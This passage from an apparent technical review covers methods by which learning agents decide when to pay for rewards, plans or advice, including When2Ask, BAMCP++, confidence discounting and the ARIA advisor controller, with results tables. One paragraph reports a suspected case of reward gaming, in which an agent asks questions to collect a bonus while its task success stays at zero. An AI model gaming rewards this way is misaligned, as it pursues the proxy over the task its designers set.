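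The difficulty is the number of possible beliefs. For two options that each give a reward of 1 or 0, Krueger and colleagues put this number on the order of n⁴ for n rounds, which is about 160,000 beliefs for 20 rounds and 10¹⁶ for 10,000 rounds.

Schulze and Evans therefore sample possible futures with Monte Carlo tree search. Their program draws a possible world from the agent's beliefs, simulates a series of actions and queries in it, and repeats this many times to estimate the value of each first move. An existing planner of this kind, BAMCP, almost never queried in a run of 30 rounds, although the ideal agent would certainly query in the first few. In BAMCP's simulations, the agent gave up reward for information and then mostly ignored it, so it could see one option succeed ten times out of ten and still be just as likely to choose the other.

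Their improved version, BAMCP++, lets the simulated agent learn from the answers to its queries. With options that succeeded 20 and 80 percent of the time, its score in runs of more than 15 rounds came close to the best possible score minus the price of three queries. In shorter runs it still asked too few questions. At 15 rounds, it still rated not asking as the better choice after 100,000 simulations, although by the arithmetic above a first question would gain 1.25 after subtracting its price. In most simulated futures that begin with a query, the agent then fails to make good use of the answer, so the program must run very many simulations to identify a good plan.

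A much simpler rule, First-N, queries the first N times the agent tries each action in each state. The table compares the two methods at a price of 0.5 per query. In the fork problems, the agent has one real choice per episode. That choice comes first in an early fork, where all later rewards depend on it, and last in a late fork.

| Problem | BAMCP++ | First-N |
|---|---|---|
| 25 random problems with five states | 60.2 | 55.7 |
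| Late fork, 30 episodes | 27.4 | 25.6 |
| Late fork, 50 episodes | 43.5 | 45.2 |
| Early fork, 30 episodes | 23.8 | 23.7 |
| Early fork, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 42.9 |

The fork rows show the longer of the two versions tested. BAMCP++ did better on the random problems and the shorter late fork, but First-N won both 50-episode comparisons, by ten points in the early fork. BAMCP++ had the same number of simulations for every problem, so they covered a smaller share of the possible futures as the problems grew. First-N asks indiscriminately at first, but a long run leaves plenty of time to make up the lost reward. Schulze and Evans add that First-N suited these problems because a similar number of queries was enough for every action. If some rewards were much noisier than others, no single N would work well.

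Planning over beliefs also takes far more computation than simpler methods, as Tucker and colleagues note. Parisi and colleagues avoid it by separating exploration from reward-seeking. Whenever the least-tried state-action pair has fallen too far behind, their agent goes to that state and tries that action, whatever reward it expects. In the corridor, this rule alone would eventually lead it to press the button.

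Some rewards stay hidden even when the agent asks to see them, for example because no supervisor works at night. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, give the agent a separate drive to observe each reward at least once. If it still hasn't seen a reward after enough attempts, it assumes the reward is the lowest possible and avoids that action. The agent may miss a high reward this way, but it doesn't keep trying forever to observe one that is always hidden. They report faster learning than with Parisi and colleagues' method in four dozen test problems.

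### Asking for rewards only when unsure

In *Reducing Reward Dependence in RL Through Adaptive Confidence Discounting*, Satici and Roberts (2025) describe an agent that trains a second network to predict rewards. The agent requests the true reward when its confidence is low and otherwise learns from the prediction. This test takes less computation than calculating the value of an answer.

The program computes overall confidence as the harmonic mean of the agent's confidence in its action and the second network's confidence in the reward. This mean stays close to the lower of the two, and the program requests a reward if it is 0.25 or less. Because the agent can be confidently wrong, the program also reduces overall confidence the longer it goes without a true reward. In the version that Satici and Roberts recommend, it multiplies overall confidence by 1/(1 + n) after n steps without a true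 reward.

They tested the method on three tasks. In Key-Lock, the agent has to fetch a key and open a lock on a 20-by-20 grid with pits and obstacles. In Fetch-Push, a robot arm pushes a block to a target, and in Parking, a car has to reach a given space facing the right way. The table shows median results for the recommended version.

| Task | Rewards needed, standard learner | Rewards needed, confidence rule | Share | Scores (standard, confidence rule) |
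|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key-Lock | 226,000 | 123,000 | 54% | 996, 967 |
| Fetch-Push | 961,000 | 216,000 | 22% | −9.7, −9.0 |
| Parking | 431,000 | 101,000 | 23% | −5.53, −5.51 |

Satici and Roberts report similar performance with as few as 20 percent of the rewards. Two of the tasks come close to that figure, but Key-Lock needed more than half of the rewards. The Fetch-Push result comes from only five runs, compared with 25 for each of the others.

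The reduction in confidence over time may explain much of the saving. Confidence can't exceed 1, and after three steps without a reward the program multiplies it by 1/4, which brings even a fully confident agent down to the threshold. The agent therefore requests a reward at least once every four steps. If the standard learners had done equally well with a reward at every fourth step, they would have needed about 240,000 rewards in Fetch-Push and 108,000 in Parking, close to what the confidence rule used. The summary results for those two tasks include no fixed schedule or random baseline that could test this explanation.

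Key-Lock does have such baselines, and the confidence measure seems to matter there. An agent that used only the reduction over time, which apparently means asking at every fourth step, needed 180,000 rewards and scored 900. Random requests took 280,000 rewards and scored 847. The confidence rule needed fewer rewards and scored higher than either.

Using confidence alone to decide when to query was unreliable. Without the reduction over time, agents in Fetch-Push stayed below a 20 percent success rate for a million steps. In Parking, an agent that relied only on confidence in its actions needed just 24,000 rewards, but its score fell to −8.88. Large reward networks also failed, apparently because they overfitted the earliest rewards and became too confident to trigger further queries.

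The threshold is also 0.25 whether a reward costs a penny or £5,000. To adapt the method to a particular price, a designer would have to test several thresholds, which would require more rewards.

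## Asking a language model for a new plan in grid worlds and simulated homes

When every question carries the same penalty, only the task reward distinguishes a useful question from a pointless one, and that reward may arrive many steps later. Three methods from 2022 and 2023 shorten the wait by evaluating each answer as soon as it arrives. *Enabling Intelligent Interactions between an Agent and an LLM* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents one of them, When2Ask, which was first posted in 2023. The agent learns when to request a new plan from a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to write plausible continuations. The model was Vicuna, which is very weak by the standards of 2026.

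### Planner, actor and mediator

The planner is a language model that receives a short description of what the agent has seen and chooses the next skill, such as exploring the room or going to the red door. An actor carries out the skill one move at a time, which can take many steps. A mediator between the planner and the actor decides at every step whether to continue with the current skill or ask for a new plan. If it asks, a translator first turns the scene into text.

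The asking policy therefore has two actions, ask and do not ask. Its state consists of the agent's observations and the skill in use, and the planner counts as part of the environment. Hu and colleagues train the policy by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that adjusts a neural network in small steps towards choices that earned more than expected. The policy tries to maximise

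Σ [ γᵗ × rₜ − λ × (1 if the agent asked and got the plan already in use, otherwise 0) ]

where rₜ is the task reward at step t and λ (lambda) is the size of the penalty. (The formula discounts only the task reward. PPO programs normally discount penalties as well, so this may be a slip of notation.)

If the agent does not ask the planner for a new plan, it continues with its current one, so a question makes no difference when the planner returns that same plan. Useless questions are usually harder to identify.

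### What the penalty teaches

Let q be the probability that the planner repeats the current plan, and g the average gain when it returns a different one. With a flat price c, a question pays if

(1 − q) × g > c

and with the same-plan penalty it pays if

(1 − q) × g > q × λ

The table compares the two in three invented situations, with c and λ both at 0.1.

| Situation | q | g | Net value, flat price | Net value, same-plan penalty |
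|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new in view | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.098 | −0.097 |
| A key has just come into view | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.090 | 0.185 |
| A slightly better plan is available | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.053 | 0.043 |

The two penalties give nearly the same result when nothing is new, but only the flat penalty rules out the question in the last row. The same-plan penalty is a poor way to control spending when a provider charges for every call, because a question that slightly improves the plan costs as much as one that changes nothing.

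The agent can learn quickly from the same-plan penalty. With a flat penalty, the agent receives −0.1 after every question and can learn that asking about the key was worthwhile only from the eventual task reward. With the same-plan penalty, it usually loses 0.1 immediately for asking when nothing is new and usually loses nothing for asking about the key, so it can learn the difference before it has ever opened a door.

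The query policy learns to predict when the planner's output will change, which is only a proxy for when a question is useful. The policy is not penalized for asking when the planner switches between two equally good plans or replaces a good plan with a bad one. In those cases, only the task reward can discourage asking.

### Results in MiniGrid

Hu and colleagues tested When2Ask on five tasks in MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds. In each task, the agent must find a key and open a locked door in a room it has only partly seen. The key may be on the floor (SimpleDoorKey), in a box (KeyInBox) or in either place (RandomBoxKey). ColoredDoorKey has several keys, only one of which matches the door, and MovingObstacle adds obstacles that can block the way. For each task, they trained policies from five random starting points and ran each on 100 new layouts.

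They compared the learned policy with three baselines. The first follows fixed rules and asks only when a skill has reached its goal or run for too long, for example 100 steps. The second asks at every step, and the third asks with 50 percent probability at each step. The table gives the average number of questions per episode, with the success rate in brackets.

| Task | Fixed rules | Always asks | Asks at random | Learned policy |
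|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleDoorKey | 1.58 (59%) | 25.78 (100%) | 12.75 (100%) | 4.24 (100%) |
| KeyInBox | 1.58 (59%) | 26.78 (100%) | 15.30 (100%) | 4.33 (100%) |
| RandomBoxKey | 1.93 (56%) | 30.26 (94%) | 16.09 (95%) | 3.61 (95%) |
| ColoredDoorKey | 2.01 (43%) | 61.96 (49%) | 23.75 (81%) | 3.29 (83%) |
| MovingObstacle | 2.29 (43%) | 39.49 (94%) | 20.70 (93%) | 6.94 (92%) |

The learned policy solved about as many tasks as random asking, with between a seventh and a third of the questions. Even the 2-point difference in ColoredDoorKey is less than one standard error. In every task except ColoredDoorKey, the learned policy's episodes were two to nine steps longer than with always asking.

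The random baseline did not ask at the same rate as the learned policy. In ColoredDoorKey, the learned policy asked at about 7 percent of steps and the random one at roughly 50 percent. An agent that asked at a random 7 percent of steps would wait about 15 steps, on average, before asking about a key that had come into view. Three such waits would nearly double the length of an episode, so good timing probably helped, though the experiment does not measure by how much.

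It also lacks a strong fixed rule as a baseline. The exploration skill sweeps the room row by row until the agent has seen everything. Under the fixed rules, the agent completes the sweep even if it sees the key at the start, and Hu and colleagues found that it often ran out of time as a result. A better rule would be to ask whenever the translator's description changes, since the planner depends on that text and would usually produce the same plan from an unchanged description. The learned policy had an advantage in finding such a rule because its network receives the difference between the current and previous views as input.

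Rewards were also less sparse for the asking policy than one would expect from the tasks. An untrained network with two options may ask about half the time, and the random baseline solved 81 to 100 percent of the episodes by doing so. Success rates stayed high throughout training while the number of questions fell. In these tasks the policy mostly had to learn which questions to drop, and the same-plan penalty gave it immediate feedback on that.

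### Why asking at every step can fail

In ColoredDoorKey, the agent that always asked succeeded in 49 percent of trials, far less often than the agent that asked half the time. Hu and colleagues trace some of its failures to the translator. In their example, the agent is carrying a purple key but needs the yellow one. The planner's instructions are to go to the yellow key and pick it up, and the agent turns left to drop the purple key first. The translator lists the objects in view but not their position relative to the agent, so its description doesn't change when the agent turns. When the agent asks again, the planner returns the same instructions, and the agent apparently starts over instead of completing them.

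Random asking breaks such a loop as soon as the agent happens to skip a few questions in a row, which probably explains much of its advantage. The same-plan penalty directly discourages the questions that keep the loop going, because each one returns the plan already in use.

Frequent planning can also make an agent erratic. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) told a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write a new plan every step, every two steps, every four steps and so on. The agent performed best at an intermediate frequency in both a graph-search task and Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. In the graph search, it backtracked the most when it planned at every step.

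The advice may also be worse than what the agent would do alone. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* compares agents in two tasks from BabyAI, a set of grid worlds with written instructions. Agents that always asked a small Qwen model did significantly worse than agents that never asked, because the model's mistaken advice replaced moves from a policy that was still improving.

A designer can prevent some of this without any learning. BRACE, a controller that Liu, You and colleagues (2026), in *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck*, developed for robots and other agents that act in a physical or simulated world, allows a new call to the planner only if three conditions hold:

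- something has triggered a request, such as repeated failures
- enough steps have passed since the last call
- the agent has followed its current plan for a minimum number of steps

The last condition would give the MiniGrid agent time to drop one key and pick up the other. If failures persist, BRACE can relax these limits.

### A simulated home

Hu and colleagues also tested When2Ask in Habitat, a realistic simulation of indoor spaces. A one-armed robot has to pick up an object from a desk and put it in the kitchen sink. The researchers separately trained its three skills: navigating, picking and placing. The robot earns 1 point for picking up the object, 1 for reaching the sink with it and 5 for placing it there.

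| Result | Fixed rules | Asks at random | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per episode | 1.00 | 295.60 | 7.99 |
| Picks up the object | 10.8% | 7.6% | 53.6% |
| Reaches the sink with it | 2.4% | 1.6% | 46.4% |
| Places it in the sink | 2.0% | 1.2% | 35.6% |

Random asking nearly always failed, unlike in MiniGrid, so the policy had to learn a better pattern of questions. The points for partial success would have helped, because a policy that asks at random picks up the object six times as often as it completes the task.

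Much of the improvement came from better transitions between skills. Under the fixed rules, the robot sometimes finishes navigating in a spot where it can't see the object, and then fails to pick it up. The learned policy can interrupt navigation when the object is in view and ask the planner for a new plan, and the planner responds with the picking skill.

In separate tests, navigating succeeded 84 percent of the time, picking 92 percent and placing 91 percent. If the robot needs to navigate twice and every transition goes smoothly, it should complete the task in about

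0.84 × 0.92 × 0.84 × 0.91 = 59 percent

of attempts. The learned policy's 35.6 percent is well short of that, and most of the shortfall comes before the robot has picked up the object.

Hu and colleagues trained policies from ten random starting points and tested only the best, in 250 trials, so a typical training run may do worse. It is even harder to judge the effect of timing from these baselines than from those in MiniGrid. One asked once and the other 296 times, so we can't tell from either how well eight badly timed questions would work. Random asking may have failed because there were so many questions. The robot resets its arm whenever it switches skills, and frequent questions could make it switch repeatedly. A baseline that asked eight evenly spaced questions would have been much more informative.

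### Rewarding answers that add relevant facts

The same-plan penalty suits an agent that asks too often. When rewards are delayed, an agent may instead stop asking before it has learned to use the answers. To prevent this, *Asking for Knowledge* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) gives the agent a bonus reward for useful answers.

Their oracle is a store of facts about a grid world. The agent can ask where a particular object is, for instance, and the oracle also answers questions that have nothing to do with the task. A network first chooses between asking and moving, and if it asks, it also chooses the words of the question. The agent keeps the answers in a notebook, which groups notes with similar wording. The bonus is

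b = β if the answer is new and belongs to the same group as the task instruction, otherwise 0

where β (beta) is a fixed positive number. Suppose the task is to find Mary's toy. The agent can earn one bonus for learning that the toy is a ball and another for learning which box contains the ball. It earns nothing for learning about Tim's toy or for asking the same question twice. The bonus arrives long before the agent opens the right box.

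Liu, Yuan and colleagues built four basic tasks and combined them into harder ones. Opening the wrong box or stepping on a dangerous tile ends the episode. The table shows success rates for an agent that cannot ask, one that can ask but has neither the bonus nor the notebook, and the full method.

| Task | Cannot ask | Can ask | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object in Box | 50.5% | 49.8% | 100% |
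| Object in Box + Danger | 0% | 0% | 90.3% |
| Object in Box + Go to Favorite | 0.1% | 0.6% | 94.3% |
| Object in Box + Open Door | 0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Danger + Go to Favorite | 0.4% | 0.2% | 100% |
| Danger + Open Door | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The agent without the bonus and notebook learned not to ask. Removing only the bonus from the full method lowered the average success rate on five tasks from 99.8 to 74.1 percent. On Object in Box, the success rate fell to about 50 percent, no better than never asking. This is good evidence that immediate rewards for relevant answers can overcome the delay.

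The bonus rewards the agent for gathering facts, but the agent must still learn by trial and error how to use them. On tasks with three or four parts, no agent succeeded more than 5 percent of the time. Liu, Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of the tasks and their very sparse rewards.

The bonus is not potential-based, a form that would leave the best policy unchanged, so the agent may also ask questions just to collect it. The researchers suspect that this happened in a text-based cooking game, where the agent's reward on the hardest task rose during training while its success rate stayed at zero. Each fact earns the bonus only once, but a world with many objects has many facts to collect.

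### Scoring the answer itself

*LaGR-SEQ* (Karimpanal, Semage and colleagues, 2023) removes the delay from the asking decision. In one of its tasks, an agent learns to stack eight cubes in order of size, and a language model, GPT-3, can predict the complete stack from a partial one. At low randomness settings, GPT-3 failed with very short stacks but predicted correctly once it was given more than 35 to 45 percent of the sequence, or about three or four cubes, so asking too early wastes a query.

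A second agent decides whether to ask. It receives 1 point if the predicted stack is correct, −1 if it is wrong and 0 for not asking. Each decision counts as a complete episode, so no reward has to propagate back from later steps. If the model is right with probability p, asking is worth

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

and the agent learns to ask in states where p is above one half. The second agent can ask only after a move that brought the stack closer to its target. Once it gets a correct prediction, the first agent follows it and the questions stop.

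| Task and model | Queries without the second agent | Queries with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube stacking, GPT-3 | 284 | 126 | 56% |
| Image completion, GPT-3 | 389.9 | 236.4 | 39% |
| Image completion, GPT-4 | 92.3 | 59.5 | 36% |

The saving in cube stacking is clear. In image completion, where the agent has to complete a simple shape, the GPT-4 difference is only slightly larger than its standard error over ten runs. The rewards may explain the weaker result. A wrong answer there earns 0, the same as not asking, so asking has an expected reward of p and is never the worse choice, even in a state where the model is right only one time in ten.

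The second agent saves queries but does not speed up learning, since the first agent learned equally well without it. The method also needs a program that can immediately check the model's answer against the target. When2Ask only needs to compare two plans, so it can work where nobody knows the solution in advance.

### Newer models and stricter comparisons

Calls to a planner have become more resource-intensive since When2Ask. The robot controller in *VLCP* (2026) consults a leading vision-language model, which takes both images and text, every 50 steps. A typical call sends 43,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and takes 18.8 seconds. At that speed, the learned policy's eight questions in Habitat would take two and a half minutes, and the 296 questions asked at random would take about an hour and a half.

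How long each question takes now also matters, as well as how many are asked. In one Habitat navigation test, Liu, You and colleagues found that a robot without BRACE completed every task, although 85.5 percent of its planning calls missed a 2.5-second deadline. Trimming less important text from the prompts lowered this to 4.7 percent without reducing success. Other researchers reduce the number of calls. In *Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot requests a new plan only when progress signals indicate that it needs one. With three control models, this took between 0.2 and 2 calls per episode, compared with 57 to 110 for checking every five steps.

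An agent can also store the model's advice for reuse. *MIRA* (Nourzad and Joe-Wong, 2026) keeps the model's suggestions and the agent's own best attempts in a shared memory. When the agent's actions resemble a useful entry, the program adds a small amount to the agent's learning signal, which helps early on when rewards are rare. This addition shrinks to zero over training, so mistakes in the model's advice should not have a lasting effect. The agent asks again only if the memory has been almost useless for several episodes. Nourzad and Joe-Wong report results comparable to those of methods that ask much more often.

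Paglieri and colleagues use a single language model to decide when to plan, write the plan and act on it. The model's reward falls with the length of each plan, whether or not the plan changes anything, so the penalty is per token, unlike a same-plan penalty. With reinforcement learning alone, an 8-billion-parameter model that could choose when to plan did worse than one that never planned. Training it first on 1,024 example games with plans at varying intervals fixed this. After both stages, it scored slightly higher than the 70-billion-parameter model without such training (0.387 against 0.379) and wrote 85 percent fewer tokens.

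A selective method can improve results for reasons other than its selectivity. In *When to ASK* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026), an agent consults a Qwen model when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The agent was tested on FrozenLake, a grid world with holes and a reward only at the goal. On maps of the size it had trained on, it gained essentially nothing from asking. On smaller maps, where it almost always failed on its own, the two largest models raised its average reward to as much as 0.95. But on those maps the agent consulted the model at every step, so the threshold was not selecting when to ask.

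*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* includes the rate-matched comparison that Hu and colleagues left out. Before each possible call, the program predicts what the model might answer and what the agent would do in response. It then estimates the gain, subtracts a safety margin and calls the model only if the result is at least the penalty for a call. On the BabyAI task GoToObj, this method made 75 to 82 calls over 60 episodes, compared with about 3,400 for always asking. It performed slightly better than never asking.

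The researchers then gave other agents the same number of calls. The program's timing beat random timing in only one of the four combinations of task and model size, and the program never did significantly better than an agent that used up its calls early. On the second task, GoToLocal, the program made about 60 calls with no measurable benefit.

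## A learned controller that decides when a cheaper model consults a stronger one

In the BabyAI tests, a language model advised a small agent that was still learning its task. Similarly, a cheaper language model, the executor, can do a task and ask a stronger one, the advisor, for guidance. In a web research test reported in Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), a small Claude model scored 41.2 percent with a larger one as its advisor and 19.7 percent alone.

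Anthropic lets the executor, the cheaper model, decide when to consult the stronger one. According to its *Advisor tool* documentation, executors tend to ask too rarely on coding tasks unless their instructions specify when to ask.

In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) use a separate program called ARIA to decide when the cheaper model consults the stronger one. The two language models stay fixed, and ARIA learns only the asking policy, a table with two values for each of 24 states. On coding tasks, ARIA did much better than random asking at nearly the same rate.

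### When ARIA can ask

ARIA runs on Magentic-One, which Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024) built for long tasks on a computer. A lead agent, the orchestrator, writes a plan, then instructs other agents one step at a time. After each step, it checks whether the team is making progress or repeating itself. A counter goes up at each sign of trouble, and when it passes two, the orchestrator stops and writes a new plan.

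Sowietzki and colleagues let ARIA choose between asking and staying silent at three kinds of contact point:

- before the orchestrator's next instruction
- when a stall is about to lead to a new plan
- just before the system delivers its final answer

If ARIA calls the advisor, the advisor receives the task and the full history so far, and returns an assessment and suggested next steps. It cannot run programs or submit an answer. The executor receives the advice through its next instruction or the new plan, and may ignore it. Before delivery, the advisor reviews the finished solution, and if it judges it off track, the executor can revise it once more.

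### The 24 states

The state combines three facts about the task so far. The first is the stage, which has four values: Frame for the first contact point, Explore for the next two, and Reason for later ones, except that the contact point before delivery is always Deliver. These names describe only the order of events, so ARIA would label a fourth contact point Reason even if the task reached it because the executor was stuck.

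The second fact is the evidence from the latest step that ran something. It is None if nothing has run, Error if the output contained a recognised failure such as a crash or a failed test, and Clean otherwise. A wrong solution can still produce Clean output. The third fact is whether the advisor has already given advice.

Four stages, three kinds of evidence and two possible histories give 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 states. Some of these can never occur. At the first contact point, for example, there has been no earlier chance to ask for advice.

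The state excludes the executor's confidence because language models are poor at recognising their own mistakes. It also omits the number of questions left, although ARIA can ask at most four times per task. ARIA therefore can't learn to save its last question for the final review.

### Learning from the final result

ARIA's return for one task is

G = Y − λ × (c̄ / Δ) × N

where Y is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, and N is the number of consultations. The average consultation costs c̄, and consulting at every contact point costs Δ per task. The setting λ is therefore roughly the price of constant consulting, measured in solved tasks. Sowietzki and colleagues set it to 0.10.

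On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems to fix, c̄ was $0.0490 and Δ was $0.1663. Each consultation therefore reduces the return by

0.10 × 0.0490 / 0.1663 = 0.029465

A question is worth asking if it raises the chance of success by more than about 3 percentage points and doesn't change how often ARIA asks later. Under this setting, a solved task is worth $1.66.

ARIA learns by the Monte Carlo method, which waits until the task is over and then updates every choice with the actual return that followed it. The result therefore reaches the first choice straight away, unlike in Q-learning. Each table entry is the plain average of all returns recorded for a given choice in a given state. Only consultations made at that choice or later reduce its return. ARIA does not discount returns (γ = 1); discounting would have favoured late questions over early ones.

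The table traces an invented task with two consultations.

| Contact point | Stage | Evidence | Advice already given | Choice | Return if the task succeeds | Return if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Frame | None | No | Silent | 0.941 | −0.059 |
| 2 | Explore | Clean | No | Silent | 0.941 | −0.059 |
| 3 | Explore | Error | No | Ask | 0.941 | −0.059 |
| 4 | Reason | Clean | Yes | Silent | 0.971 | −0.029 |
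| 5 | Deliver | Clean | Yes | Ask | 0.971 | −0.029 |

Suppose that before this task, the entry for asking at the third contact point was 0.40, the average of nine visits, and the entry for staying silent there was 0.42. If the task succeeds, the entry for asking becomes

(9 × 0.40 + 0.941) / 10 = 0.454

and ARIA now prefers to ask in that state. If the task fails, the entry falls to 0.354 and ARIA still prefers silence. The two penalties together change the new average by only 0.006, while success or failure changes it by 0.1.

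The table is noisy because it gives so much weight to single results. In the three training runs on SWE-bench, ARIA was free to choose either option in 2,373 decisions, or about 23 per run for each entry that could occur. If half the tasks succeed, the difference between two averages of 23 results has a standard error of about 0.15, five times the penalty for a consultation. With this much data, ARIA can learn that advice is very useful in some state, but not whether it raises the success rate by the 3 percentage points needed to offset the penalty.

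ARIA's training is epsilon-greedy, with the share of random choices falling from 40 to 10 percent over the first 110 tasks and then staying there. Throughout training, it therefore has at least a 5 percent chance of choosing the lower-valued option. In testing, it makes no random choices and does not consult the stronger model if the two values are equal or the state never came up in training.

### The experiment

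The executor was Gemini 3 Flash, set to reason briefly, and the advisor was Gemini 3.1 Pro, set to reason at length. Besides SWE-bench, Sowietzki and colleagues used Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has varied command-line tasks, and the telecom part of τ²-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated customer.

| | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 50 | 27 | 20 |
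| Passes through them | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Test tasks | 50 | 50 | 40 |

They trained three separate policies for each benchmark and ran every test three times. For SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, they removed training tasks that neither model had solved in earlier runs, but kept such tasks in the tests. The 50 Terminal-Bench test tasks included 15 that neither model had ever solved. Advice may therefore have looked more useful in training than it was in testing.

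The next table gives the average success rate, with the cost of one run through the test set in brackets. Every method that could ask repeatedly was limited to four questions.

| Method | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executor alone | 18.0% ($11.48) | 21.3% ($9.76) | 72.5% ($5.07) |
| Advisor does the whole task | 62.0% ($45.90) | 51.3% ($60.99) | 98.3% ($22.50) |
| Asks at the first contact point only | 24.0% ($10.90) | 24.0% ($11.34) | 70.0% ($5.69) |
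| Orchestrator decides when to ask | 29.3% ($15.77) | 30.0% ($18.47) | 87.5% ($6.16) |
| Asks at random | 28.0% ($17.33) | 30.7% ($22.25) | 85.8% ($8.24) |
| Asks at every contact point | 34.0% ($21.39) | 35.3% ($27.94) | 87.5% ($9.01) |
| Fixed rule | 41.3% ($21.50) | 34.7% ($27.47) | 83.3% ($7.13) |
| ARIA | 48.0% ($22.09) | 34.7% ($24.93) | 93.3% ($7.77) |

On SWE-bench, ARIA closed 68 percent of the gap between the two models for $22.09, less than half the cost of using the stronger model alone. Giving a random 31 percent of the tasks to the stronger model and the rest to the weaker one, with no consultations, would cost the same and solve about 32 percent of the tasks.

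Programs that choose a model for each whole task did no better than such a mixture on SWE-bench. RouteLLM, which chooses before work begins, solved 30 percent of the tasks for $25.03. AutoMix, which runs the cheaper model first and then checks its answer, solved 52 percent but cost $59.68, more than using the stronger model for everything.

### How much timing added

Asking at random used 2.53 questions per SWE-bench task, compared with ARIA's 2.78. It raised success by 10 points over the executor alone, or about 4 points per question, so asking at random as often as ARIA did would have added about 11 points. ARIA added 30 points, which leaves about 19 attributable to when it asked. The same calculation gives 6 points for timing on τ²-bench and 4 on Terminal-Bench.

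ARIA clearly beat random asking only on SWE-bench, where it solved 72 of 150 attempts and random asking solved 42. The 150 attempts cover only 50 tasks, but the difference would still be about two standard errors if the three attempts at each task counted as one. On Terminal-Bench the difference is less than one standard error. In *LEASH* (2026), where a cheaper model hands a computer task over to a stronger one, random handovers also did worse, scoring about 9 points lower at equal cost.

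The fixed rule is a harder test for ARIA. Sowietzki and colleagues based it on Anthropic's advice to ask before settling on an approach, when stuck, and before finishing. On SWE-bench, it came within 7 points of ARIA, a difference of little more than one standard error. On Terminal-Bench, both solved 34.7 percent of attempts, but ARIA cost 9 percent less. Each solved 12 attempts that the other failed, and asking at every contact point solved one more attempt out of 150 than either. On τ²-bench, ARIA beat the fixed rule by 10 points.

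The limit of four questions also explains part of ARIA's advantage over asking at every contact point. A SWE-bench task has between five and six contact points on average, so an agent that asks at each one often has no question left for the final review. When Sowietzki and colleagues raised the limit to ten, constant asking solved 54.7 percent of the tasks for $27.81. This was more than ARIA solved, and each additional task cost about $1.70, close to the $1.66 that a solved task is worth under ARIA's own settings. A designer willing to pay that much could do without a learned policy on SWE-bench. On τ²-bench, however, the higher limit lowered the success rate.

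### What ARIA learned in each domain

On SWE-bench, 53.5 percent of ARIA's questions came just before delivery. The table lists some of the states and how many of the three trained policies ask in each.

| Stage and evidence | Advice already given | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame, None | No | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Explore, Clean | No | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Reason, Clean | No | 3 | 0 | 2 |
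| Reason, Clean | Yes | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reason, Error | No | 0 | 1 | never reached |
| Reason, Error | Yes | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Deliver, Clean | No | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Deliver, Clean | Yes | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Deliver, Error | Yes | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The random choices in training allow a direct estimate of the effect of asking in a given state. On SWE-bench, asking before delivery, with clean output and no earlier advice, raised the chance of success by 54 percentage points. The 95 percent interval is wide, from 15 to 85 points. A review at that stage can catch a wrong solution that produces no error message.

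Advice before delivery also gives the executor another chance to revise its work, so ARIA's advantage over random asking comes partly from using a different kind of help. Sowietzki and colleagues did not test an agent that always asks before delivery and at no other time, which would show how much of the benefit comes from this one rule.

Another state shows why ARIA needs to learn from the final outcome. When a SWE-bench task was in the Reason stage, had an error and had already received advice, asking again lowered the chance of an error-free next step by 35 percentage points. Yet it appeared to raise the chance of eventual success by 23 points (interval −3 to 46). The advice may have sent the executor back to do more work, which produced more errors before it helped. A policy that judged each question by the next step would have learned not to ask in this state.

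On τ²-bench, 82 percent of the questions came in the Reason stage. Conversations on this benchmark have about 18 contact points, and all three policies ask again after receiving advice as long as the latest result is clean, so they would tend to use up their four questions soon after asking the first. ARIA may have learned only roughly when to start asking, and may have stopped only because it reached the limit.

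The three Terminal-Bench policies look much less consistent. They all agree in only 6 of the 17 listed states, and three coin tosses per state would all match in about four. The tasks vary widely, so two tasks in the same state may need quite different decisions. This fits with the small effect of timing on that benchmark.

### When the orchestrator decides for itself

In one comparison, Sowietzki and colleagues removed ARIA and let the orchestrator call on the advisor as it would any other agent in the team. It rarely did, averaging 0.41 requests per task on SWE-bench, 0.61 on Terminal-Bench and 0.48 on τ²-bench. The requests also came later than ARIA's. On SWE-bench, 77 percent fell in the last third of the task, compared with 47 percent of ARIA's. On τ²-bench, the figures were 76 percent and 7 percent.

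These few requests had some value, since the orchestrator solved about as many SWE-bench tasks as random asking did with six times as many requests. But total cost rose by $4.29 with about 20 requests, several times the price of the advice. Adding the advisor apparently changed the system's work in other ways too, so the requests may not fully explain the result.

Other models may be better at judging when to ask for help. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 5, which consulted the stronger Claude Fable 5 about once per task on SWE-bench Pro, another coding test. Together, the two models reached about 92 percent of the performance of Fable 5 alone, at 63 percent of the cost.

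### Raising the price of a question

Sowietzki and colleagues also built SWE-bench policies for higher values of λ without retraining ARIA. They recalculated every return from the tasks recorded at λ = 0.10 using the new penalty, built a new table from the results, and tested the new policies on fresh runs. The last two columns here, calculated from their figures, show the average return on the test tasks at each value of λ.

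| λ | Penalty per question | Questions per task | Cost | Success | Return of the policy built for this price | Return of the original policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
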